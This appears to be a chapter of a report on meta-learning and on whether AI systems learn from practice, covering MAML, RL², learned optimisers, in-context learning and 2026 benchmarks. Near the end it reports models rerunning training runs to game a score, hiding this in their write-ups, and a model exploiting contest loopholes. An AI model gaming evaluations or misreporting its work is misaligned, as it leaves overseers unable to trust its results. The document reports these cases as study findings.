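Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept gradient descent as the learning method and had the outer loop search only for good starting weights. In the notation used earlier, ω is the set of starting weights. Their algorithm, MAML, has five steps:

1. Set ω to random values.
2. Draw a batch of tasks from the training distribution.
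3. For each task, make a copy of ω and improve it with one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples. With one step of size α, the copy becomes θ = ω − α∇L(ω), where ∇L is the gradient of that task's loss.
4. Measure each copy's loss on fresh examples of its own task.
5. Change ω slightly in the direction that most reduces the sum of these losses, discard the copies and return to step 2.

MAML therefore looks for the weights that will be best after some learning, which may not be the best weights before it. Suppose one of the one-weight tasks has k = 1 and the right answer 0, another has k = 3 and the right answer 10, and the step size is 0.25. Ordinary training on both tasks together ends at w = 7.5, where their total loss is 37.5. MAML ends at w = 2.5, where the total loss is 87.5. But after one gradient step on each task, the total loss is 7.0 if w starts at 2.5 and 16.4 if it starts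 at 7.5. A single step removes most of the error on the steeper task (k = 3), so MAML can start nearer the answer to the shallower one.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on image recognition with classes that the outer loop had never used. The network received one or five labelled pictures of each of five classes and then classified new pictures, so guessing would score 20%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, it scored 98.7% with one example of each class. On MiniImagenet, a collection of photographs, it scored 48.7% with one example and 63.1% with five, compared with 28.9% and 49.8% for a network trained on the outer loop's classes and then fine-tuned in the usual way. With MAML, simulated robots also adapted to running in a new direction or at a new speed after one or a few gradient steps.

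These were real gains, but the new tasks closely resembled the old ones. The 24 test classes in MiniImagenet came from the same collection of photographs as the 64 training classes, and the robots' training had already included running at other speeds.

The inner loop also did less than it seemed to. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with MAML and then let only the last layer adapt to new tasks. Accuracy on MiniImagenet fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The outer loop had found visual features that suited all the classes, and the inner loop mainly matched outputs to classes. Results were about the same when they also removed the inner loop from the other layers during training.

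A forecaster who watched these scores rise could therefore have mistaken improvements in image recognition for a better ability to learn. A system that succeeds by reusing features has no obvious advantage on a task that needs different features.

### A memory that does the learning

In *RL²*, published a year before MAML, Duan, Schulman, Sutskever and colleagues (2016) let the outer loop produce the inner learning method as well. They used a recurrent network, which carries its internal activity from one time step to the next. At each step it received the same inputs as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm: the current observation, its last action, the reward and a signal that a game had ended. The network kept its activity through several games in the same environment, and the researchers cleared it only before a new environment. The outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning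 algorithm, slowly adjusted the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the games in an environment.

Hoppmann and Scholz explain that the objective encourages the network to explore without rewarding exploration directly, because an agent that quickly finds out what an environment is like earns more in the later games. After training, the network learns each new environment in context, as the quadratic network of 2001 learned its functions, but it also has to choose which experience to learn from.

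Duan and colleagues first tried it on a classic problem in which a player has a limited number of pulls on several slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The Gittins index, a method from 1979, is the optimal strategy for a version with unlimited pulls. The table gives average winnings over 1,000 new sets of machines.

| Machines | Pulls | Random play | Gittins index | RL² |
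|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² nearly matched a method people had designed for this problem, and slightly beat it when there were few pulls. It fell furthest behind with 50 machines and 500 pulls. The same network closed that gap when the researchers trained it to imitate the Gittins index, so it could carry out the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

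A maze experiment tested transfer, which the slot machine experiment did not, because the new slot machines came from the same distribution as the training ones. The researchers trained the network on small mazes, five cells to a side, with two attempts at each maze. In new mazes of that size it needed an average of 52 steps to reach the target at the first attempt and 39 at the second, because it usually retained the target's location. In mazes nine cells to a side, larger than any it had trained on, it needed 180 steps and then 152. Its second route was no longer than its first in 92% of the small mazes but only 71% of the large ones, and it sometimes lost the target's location and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs. The learned method therefore carried over to larger mazes made of the same parts, but it worked less reliably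 there.

### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Nearly all neural networks are trained with hand-designed optimisers, most often Adam or its variant AdamW. Since training any new model requires an optimiser, a much better learned one would speed up the whole field.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built VeLO at Google in the largest attempt to train a learned optimizer. Tiny networks take statistics about each weight and its gradients and output the change to that weight, while larger networks adjust the tiny ones to suit each part of the model. They trained VeLO on thousands of small machine-learning problems, including image classifiers and language models. Training took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month.

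The outer loop could not easily follow a gradient back through each training run, because a small change to the optimiser alters the first step, which alters the second, and so on. If every step multiplies the effect by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, and at 0.9 it almost disappears. Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, argues that no technique can fully overcome this problem, and that only random trials, judged over long periods, can train a system to learn. Random trials also take a lot of computation. Yom estimates that when measurements are noisy, the number of trials needed to find the direction of improvement grows at least with the square of the number of parameters. Metz and colleagues used random trials, making small random changes to VeLO, running each training run to the end and moving VeLO towards the changes that gave lower final losses.

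On 83 test tasks similar to the training ones, VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam on every task, even when the researchers had tuned Adam's step size for that task. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than sixteen times as fast on 14%. Metz and colleagues also looked for failures and found them on tasks unlike the training ones. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, and few of its training models were even a twentieth of that size. It got worse on runs approaching 200,000 steps, the longest it had trained on. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still instead of walking.

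*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test of VeLO on four standard problems, against five hand-designed optimisers with default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four, and on image recognition its training loss was more than twice Adam's. VeLO also needs to be told in advance how many steps the run will take. On one problem it reached its target in time only when given a number 25% too low, and on another only when given the correct number. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the earlier results looked better partly because Metz and colleagues had tested VeLO mostly on tasks similar to those it was trained on.

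The compute needed to train such optimisers has since fallen sharply. *Celo* (2025) describes a learned optimiser that took 24 GPU-hours to train, roughly a 120,000th of VeLO's chip-hours, though the chips differ. *Celo2* (2026) reports one that took a few GPU-hours to train and outperforms VeLO on large tasks, including training a language model with 1.3 billion weights. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes optimisers trained only on four simple image tasks, each with a network that had a single layer of 32 units. The best of them beat well-tuned AdamW on every large task tested, including language models with hundreds of millions of weights, so what it learned transferred widely, both to another kind of data and to networks thousands of times larger.

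However, Muon, a human-designed optimiser from 2024, reached a lower loss on the language models. Learned optimisers have so far beaten a human design from the 2010s but not this newer one, so they do not yet have the large lead that Clune expects. They also train the usual kinds of model only somewhat faster, and the resulting models are no better at learning new tasks.

### GPT-3 and in-context learning without an outer loop of tasks

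The largest advance in learning to learn was GPT-3, which came from outside this research programme in 2020. OpenAI had trained the model's 175 billion weights only to predict text.

Brown and colleagues' arithmetic tests show GPT-3's in-context learning more clearly than the trivia scores given earlier. On three-digit addition, the model scored 34.2% with only an instruction (zero-shot), 65.5% with one worked example (one-shot) and 80.4% with several (few-shot). The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers. The next largest version, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than one in ten right, though researchers dispute how much such jumps between model sizes depend on how a test is scored.

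GPT-3 already had some method for adding before it saw any examples, since it got a third of the sums right from an instruction alone. The examples may mostly have made clear which method to use and how to write the answer. This resembles what Raghu and colleagues found in MAML, where most of the learning had happened in the outer loop, before the new task arrived. But MAML needed a separate outer loop for each family of tasks, while the same frozen GPT-3 could add, translate, answer questions and use an invented word in a sentence.

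Researchers in explicit meta-learning have accepted the comparison. Yom calls gradient descent unfit to produce true learners, but still considers few-shot learning in language models, together with cheap fine-tuning, the closest machine learning has come to learning as easily as a child does. Yom says that networks that rewrite their own learning algorithm as they learn, which Schmidhuber has aimed to build since the early 1990s, have not worked in experiments.

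A forecaster who followed the meta-learning literature in 2019 would have seen steady progress on tests of narrow tasks, like MiniImagenet. Those scores gave no sign that a text predictor would soon learn a wider range of tasks than any system with an explicit outer loop. But GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could attempt translation and summaries without training for either, though it did them badly. The idea that a network's activity can do the learning was also already familiar from RL² and the quadratic network. Still, few people expected ordinary text to be a broad enough training distribution.

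This is only one case, and the next advance might still come from the research programme. But it shows how a forecast that names a method can go wrong. A question about whether "a meta-learning algorithm" would reach some score by 2021 could have resolved as no, even though GPT-3 had appeared the year before.

### Abrupt changes in small systems

GPT-3 is of little use for studying how in-context learning arises, because nobody can count the tasks in its training text. In two later studies, researchers used small transformers and set the number of training tasks themselves.

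In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made tasks from pictures of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same random way and shuffled the labels, so that pictures of a 3 might all be labelled 7. The network received a series of labelled pictures and had to label the next one. Because the labels were arbitrary, it could do well on a new task only by learning from that task's examples.

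When there were few training tasks, the networks memorised them and failed on new ones. With many tasks and a large enough network, they learned a general method that also worked on new tasks, and partly on other kinds of pictures, such as clothing. Few runs fell between these two outcomes. Near the boundary, runs that differed only in their random starting point could end in either one. A run could also do no better than guessing for a long time and then improve quickly. Changes to the training, such as larger batches of tasks or a bias towards some tasks, made this improvement come sooner.

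In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a threshold that they could compare with exact mathematics. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example paired eight inputs, x, with an output, y, equal to w·x plus noise. The network saw examples from a task and had to predict the output for new inputs. The researchers trained networks on a fixed set of M tasks and compared the networks' predictions with those of two strategies.

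One strategy remembers the hidden lists of all M training tasks. It gives each list w_i the weight

exp( −E_i / 2σ² ),

where E_i is the sum of that list's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then predicts with the weighted average of the lists. This is the best possible strategy if every future task is one of the M, but it does badly on a task that isn't. The other strategy, ridge regression, stores no tasks and calculates an estimate directly from the examples:

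w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This works for any hidden list drawn from the broad distribution the training tasks came from.

With few tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorised the lists, and with many they behaved like ridge regression. The threshold lay between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000). Longer training made the networks more like the memorising strategy below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where they solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

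A forecaster who considered what networks find easy might have predicted that these thresholds exist, but not where they lie. As M grows, the lists become harder to store and remembering them helps less, so networks should eventually do better with a general method. The mathematics alone would have suggested no threshold, because memorising gives the lowest expected loss on the training tasks however large M is. Raventós and colleagues found their threshold by training many networks with different values of M, and it shifted when they changed the size of the network or the way they trained it. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, even someone who knew every setting could not have predicted whether a run near the boundary would memorise or generalise.

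Predicting the result of a training run is much easier after a few dozen cheap runs. Forecasters of large models rarely have this advantage, because each run costs too much to repeat and nobody knows how to count the tasks in the training data.

Both studies give some support to people who expect sudden advances. A general method of learning replaced memorising because researchers supplied more varied tasks, not because they had a new idea. But the method was general only in that it could learn any hidden list of eight numbers, or any scrambling of small pictures. The experiments do not show that a similar threshold separates today's models from the ability to learn whatever people can learn.

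### Learning rules that machines discovered

More recent work has returned to explicit outer loops with far more computation. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an outer loop to find a reinforcement learning rule. They represented the rule as a neural network, the meta-network, instead of the usual hand-written equations.

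Hundreds of agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, using the same meta-network. Besides choosing actions, each agent made extra predictions that the researchers had given no meaning. The meta-network started with random weights, so its instructions were useless at first. The outer loop estimated how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance and adjusted it accordingly. The extra predictions gradually became useful, and some came to signal large rewards and other important events a moderate time ahead.

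Oh and colleagues tested the resulting rule, DiscoRL, on tasks unlike those it was discovered on. They discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it to train agents on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They discovered a second version, Disco103, on all three collections and tested it on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best human-designed rules on a number of these benchmarks. It worked in games with very different images and controls, and with larger agents than any used in the discovery process. The rule also improved as the researchers added more, and more varied, environments, so the outer loop had not yet reached the best rule it could produce.

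This is the strongest result so far for Clune's view that learning algorithms will eventually be learned instead of designed by hand, as happened with visual features. But the researchers still chose what information the rule receives and what form its instructions take, and a fundamentally different approach to reinforcement learning would lie outside the space they searched. Every environment also supplied a clear reward, which most work outside games does not. The rule transfers without the skills agents learned using it, so a new agent must still learn its game from scratch by playing.

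Rules discovered by other methods transfer differently. Goldie and colleagues trained several kinds of learned rule on a simulated robot or on simplified Atari games and tested them on both, and on other environments. They compared neural networks with algorithms that a language model wrote. When the task was to replace part of the loss function in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the language model's versions did worse than the neural networks on the training environments but better on unfamiliar ones.

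Goldie and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the language model started from PPO and changed it only a little. In another test, its best optimiser was almost identical to Adam and again did better on unfamiliar tasks than the neural network, which had become too specialised. Much of the good transfer therefore came from the human-designed starting algorithm. The language model also needed a step size tuned for each new environment, and when an optimiser had about twenty unusual inputs, it used them very poorly. Each method had only one discovery run. The language model was o3-mini, which is far weaker than the models of 2026, so a current model might well make better use of the extra inputs.

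Adding a second learner tests Disco103 harder than a new game does, because the outer loop had used only single-agent environments, where the world does not adapt to the learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired agents using Disco103 with partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with its partner's untrained version, it scored 0.12 less than it had before training. The improvement depended on the partner, which could not have been seen from the team score alone.

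With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method for teams, both with the original partner and with unfamiliar ones. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their own partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, where the Disco103 agents scored 10.0. The MAPPO agents did worse with unfamiliar partners because they had learned habits that led to collisions. So the Disco103 rule worked on a kind of task left out of its training, though not reliably.

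Luo and Li attribute part of the problem to the rule ignoring how an agent's own learning changes what its partner learns. They also trained the rule further in environments with partners. In the cooking game, this made later agents worse if the partner had learned from shared experience during the extra training, and better if it had learned separately. Adding new kinds of task to the training distribution can therefore make a learned rule worse, even on tasks of that kind.

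## Tests of whether current models learn from practice

Nobody outside the company that made a commercial model can list its training data, so testers choose a task that probably wasn't in it, let the model practise, and check whether it improves.

The argument for a sudden jump depends more on the ability to learn from practice than on any particular skill, since a model that starts well but never improves gains new skills only when its developers retrain it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) also raises the safety concern that a model that learns on the job could acquire dangerous capabilities after its release, when evaluators have already tested for them.

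### Separating learning from skill

A test of whether a model learns from practice needs a score with practice and a score without it. The difference is the gain from practice. A high score alone doesn't show learning. Suppose one model completes 12 of a game's 21 objectives on both its first and tenth attempts, while another improves from 3 to 9. The first model is the better player, but only the second has learned from practice.

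Even the gain can mislead, because the best score tends to rise with more attempts whether or not the model learns. If scores varied evenly between 0 and 10 and practice did nothing, the best of two attempts would average 6.7 and the best of ten 9.1, so testers have to compare equal numbers of attempts. Familiarity is harder to rule out. A model that has never seen a game may have trained on hundreds of similar ones, or on keeping notes and revising plans in general, and it might still fail to learn a different kind of task.

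### The board game that models could not learn, and then could

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built its test around Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is fairly obscure, nearly all of it is text on cards, and playing well takes both long-term planning and turn-by-turn tactics. The benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced player two to four hours, and it counts up to 21 objectives.

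A model plays the same five days repeatedly and is told that only the last playthroughs count. It can consult the rules, the cards and a map. Its context fills up several times in each playthrough, and each time, software replaces the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. To keep a specific lesson, the model has to write it in its notes.

In July 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not improved over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored their predecessors of a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start.

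The models' play suggests why they were stuck. Damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 and lasts about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which allows fewer than eight rounds, and their rate hardly changed with practice. The models also explored little. Players build their own decks from 32 broad types, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest, yet Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1.

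Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of, but the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the problem was that the models could not write notes as useful as a person's.

Epoch read the July result as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It also said that companies could probably raise the scores by training models for such games, but may not have bothered to.

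Later that month, Epoch introduced a cleaner measure of learning. It compares runs in which a model has eight practice playthroughs before two scored ones with runs that have only the two scored playthroughs. The learning score is the better scored playthrough with practice minus the better one without, which deals with the problem of luck described above. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the page that documents the benchmark, reports learning scores of zero or below at that time.

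Generality Labs, which Epoch had hired to audit the benchmark, thought the set-up was partly to blame. It praised the game as a test but found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it counts keeping good notes as part of the ability being tested.

Technical settings also affected scores a good deal. When Epoch lowered the point at which compaction happens from nearly the whole context to 250,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. Each change amounts to between two and three objectives, about as much as most leading models later gained from practice.

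The results changed in September with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 October Epoch AI reported that the model had scored perfectly on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had played the card without exploiting its full potential. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player skip much of the planning the benchmark is meant to test, and has published Astra's score under the ban.

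Banning the card is reasonable, because a perfect score obtained with it is weak evidence of all-round skill, and a model that finds the trick early has no room left to improve. But finding the one card that breaks a game is a good example of working something out, and the ban removes it. Epoch accepts that the trick was legitimate, and its best human player had used it too. When Epoch tested several other leading models with and without the card, their scores hardly changed.

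Learning scores rose in the same months. By October, most leading models completed two or three more objectives with practice than without, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting. By early December, the Epoch researcher Benjamin Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou did not include Opus 5.5, perhaps because its large gain came in only one setting.

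The comparison with people is rough. Epoch's 15 human players came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and were paid by the hour. Two dropped out. People can't forget the game and start afresh, so Epoch measures their learning by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two. The players knew that the early playthroughs didn't count and may have tried less hard on them, which would exaggerate their improvement, although Epoch saw nobody deliberately waste one.

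This clear negative result held for less than half a year. Anyone who treated it in July as a lasting limit of language models would have been badly wrong by December. Epoch had asked whether the limit would last and promised to keep testing.

The newer models may have improved because they are better learners in general or because their developers trained them on more tasks that reward good notes, and results from a single game can't show which. The order of events fits Christiano's view better than Byrnes's, since companies sold models that learned a little from practice before they sold any that learned nearly as well as people. But the steps came months apart instead of years, and Byrnes could reply that a language model with a notebook is not the kind of learner he means.

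### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests learning on a shorter scale. It puts the player into a small turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. The player has to work out both by trying things, and then win. ARC Prize first had the games played by about 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to puzzle-solving talent. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

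ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds the game to the model and stores what the model keeps between steps. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it handles long games with compaction, which condenses the earlier context. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

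| Effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high effort, GPT-6 Astra scores either 54.8% or 99.9% with the same weights, depending on what the software lets it remember. If ARC Prize had run only the standard harness, people would reasonably have concluded that the model fails nearly half of the test. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

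With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Each action gives the model some experience with the game, so the number of actions is close to a direct measure of how much experience it needs. That number excludes the model's reasoning between moves, which may be very long.

Before the launch, the designers expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and thought a model able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person. They now describe a pattern closer to all or nothing, where once a leading model has understood a game's mechanics, it plays about as efficiently as people do. Their prediction had no date or probability, but it was better than many forecasts about AI because it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

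ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has now passed the test for the efficiency half of that definition, for one kind of skill. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite, reachable goal.

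### Learning curves over twelve hours

Practice in real work usually means improving one piece of work in response to criticism. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measured this kind of improvement on 134 tasks in software engineering, scientific data analysis, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Each task takes human experts 57 hours on average. The AI agent, a model that works on its own with tools, has at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests without limit and can also submit its work to a hidden judge that returns scores or comments.

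Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, ran five models three times on every task. Single runs were irregular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some setbacks. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far rose along a smooth curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. ByteDance Seed calls this a log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. If S_max is 60 points, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 40 after four, 48 after eight and 53 after sixteen, so each of these doublings adds less than the one before.

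The researchers explain the curve with a model in which every task is a network of small achievements, and each one the agent has unlocked makes its neighbours easier to unlock. In the simplest case, where every achievement helps every other equally, let x be the share unlocked and u the logarithm of t/t_mid. Progress needs both something to build on and something left to do, so

dx/du = βx(1 − x).

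The solution is x = 1/(1 + e^(−βu)), which is the curve above because e^(−βu) = (t_mid/t)^β. The explanation assumes that progress depends on the logarithm of time.

The log-sigmoid curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average score (R² = 0.998). Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The data therefore give little reason to prefer this explanation to another. The forecasts are more impressive, because the researchers used only the first six and a half hours of a run to predict the average score over the rest of the twelve hours, with a typical error below one point.

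The smoothness comes from averaging over many tasks. The error of the fit falls steadily as more tasks go into the average, while individual tasks still show plateaus and breakthroughs. A forecaster can therefore predict the average very well and still have no idea when an agent will make the breakthrough on a particular problem, such as devising a new learning algorithm.

ByteDance Seed also found that the learning speed of leading agents had doubled about every three months since September 2025. If that continued for a year, learning speed would increase sixteenfold, but the trend is based on less than a year of models, or about three doublings.

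In the same month, Epoch found no sign that learning on the fly had improved over the previous year. Both groups had tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but their results are compatible because they measure different things. An agent in EdgeBench mostly keeps what it has built, so its work on a program or a proof carries over to the next hour even if it has learned nothing from it. In Earthborne Rangers, everything starts again and only a lesson can carry over. EdgeBench's curve also tracks the best score so far, which can never fall and would rise somewhat through luck alone. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because agents did better when they continued from their earlier experience than when they restarted independently.

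### Results that point the other way

Several other tests from 2026 found that learning was patchy. When Epoch ran Earthborne Rangers in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming harnesses, the July models did no better than in Epoch's simple harness. A good harness greatly improved Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, so better harnesses help in some unfamiliar games but not in others.

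Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* reverses the usual arrangement by keeping the tasks the same and expanding the harness, as a company does when it adds tools, written procedures and specialist agents. Leading agents sometimes failed at tasks they had already solved, only because they had more to choose from. In the worst case, the benchmark's measure of performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. The weights had not changed, so this was not catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, but a user would notice the same loss of ability. Agents that stored experience as they worked adapted inconsistently to new tools.

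Dedicated memory products don't solve the problem yet. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues built CL-BENCH, a test of continual learning that covers fields from database queries to forecasting disease outbreaks and scores agents by how much they improve with experience. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, plain in-context learning, which leaves earlier experience in the prompt, beat products designed to give models a memory.

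People also keep a clear lead in some games. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a card-based video game nearly ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel, which the models know less about. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of runs at the old game's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, which is easier. The best human players win an estimated 85% and 95%. Even so, the best models went from barely beating the old game to winning over 90% of runs at its normal setting within six months. Astra's respectable result on the sequel also suggests that its skill doesn't come only from what people have written about the old game.

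### Weights, months and open-ended goals

None of these benchmarks lets a model change its weights, so they can't settle the question raised earlier of whether a model that learns a skill from a user on Monday still has it in its weights on Friday. Whatever the model learns is in its context, notes or saved work, and deleting those restores the original model. This may matter less than it seems to, since people also rely on notebooks, and a developer can keep an agent's files indefinitely. But using a skill practised for years doesn't feel like looking things up in a notebook, and nobody knows how much of such skill can be written down.

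The time scales are also short. ByteDance Seed's longest runs lasted 72 hours, on 18 of the tasks, and ten playthroughs of the five days in Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. A person in a new job works about 2,000 hours in the first year. Under the log-sigmoid in the example above, an agent would have 58 of its 60 points after 72 hours and would gain less than two more over the rest of the year. It is unknown whether real agents would level off like that or keep finding new things to learn, as people do. Epoch tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10 and dropped the longer runs because they made little difference, but it did most of those runs before the models that learn well were available.

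All the tests also have a score, so an agent can compare what it did with the result and try again, as weather forecasters can. Much valuable work gives no such feedback at the time, including some of the research into new ways of learning. A researcher can measure whether a finished method works, but must choose which idea to spend the next month on without a score.

### Whether AI can invent better ways of learning

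An AI system that did this research well would itself be an outer loop. The narrowest tests give it one well-defined piece of the work. About 60 researchers contributed the 45 tasks in RSI Bench, which is named after recursive self-improvement. Each task gives the agent a working baseline to improve in up to 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) score an agent by how much of the gap between the baseline and a theoretically perfect result it closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, it has closed 71% of the gap.

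The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Some of the perfect scores may be unattainable, and Yi and Gosai give no human result, so the shortfall from 100% doesn't measure how far the models are behind researchers. The change over time is easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, had closed 24.9%.

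*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, though two papers are a small sample. A post about the study on AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, criticizes most benchmarks of AI research for covering only narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

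Epoch's InnovationEval falls between these approaches because it leaves the research open-ended but scores the result numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first round. The evaluators chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to each invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

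Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier methods. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the extra time and excluding the gains Sol had made improperly.

When their ideas failed, both models improperly repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a useless method would eventually look good by chance. Fable 5's reasoning described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory that relied on such reports could easily believe in a breakthrough in learning that had never happened, so it would have to check every result.

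Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, so they should have had to implement a method rather than invent one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to rebuild it but gave up after some bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when the evaluators gave it the paper, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

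Other evidence suggests that models sometimes come up with new ideas. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of an existing method. A Fable model introduced new ideas and set a record, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. This is consistent with InnovationEval, because AI that writes code and runs experiments can double the pace of research while humans still supply most of the new methods.

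InnovationEval is also a hard test. SDPO is a single invention, chosen because it worked, and most ideas that human researchers try over 3,000 GPU-hours fail too. It would be fairer to give several human teams the same baseline and computing budget, without telling them about SDPO, and count how many came up with anything as good. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other inventions, and they expect recent models to do far better than those from a year earlier.

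## Measurements of how often progress jumps

A new learning method would bring general capability suddenly only if it carried AI far beyond the existing trend. Records of past progress in AI and other technologies show how often inventions have far exceeded earlier trends.

A discontinuity is a single advance far above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose training normally becomes three times as efficient each year, so that the same result takes a third of the computation it took a year before. If someone then finds a method that is ten times as efficient, the jump is worth

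log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

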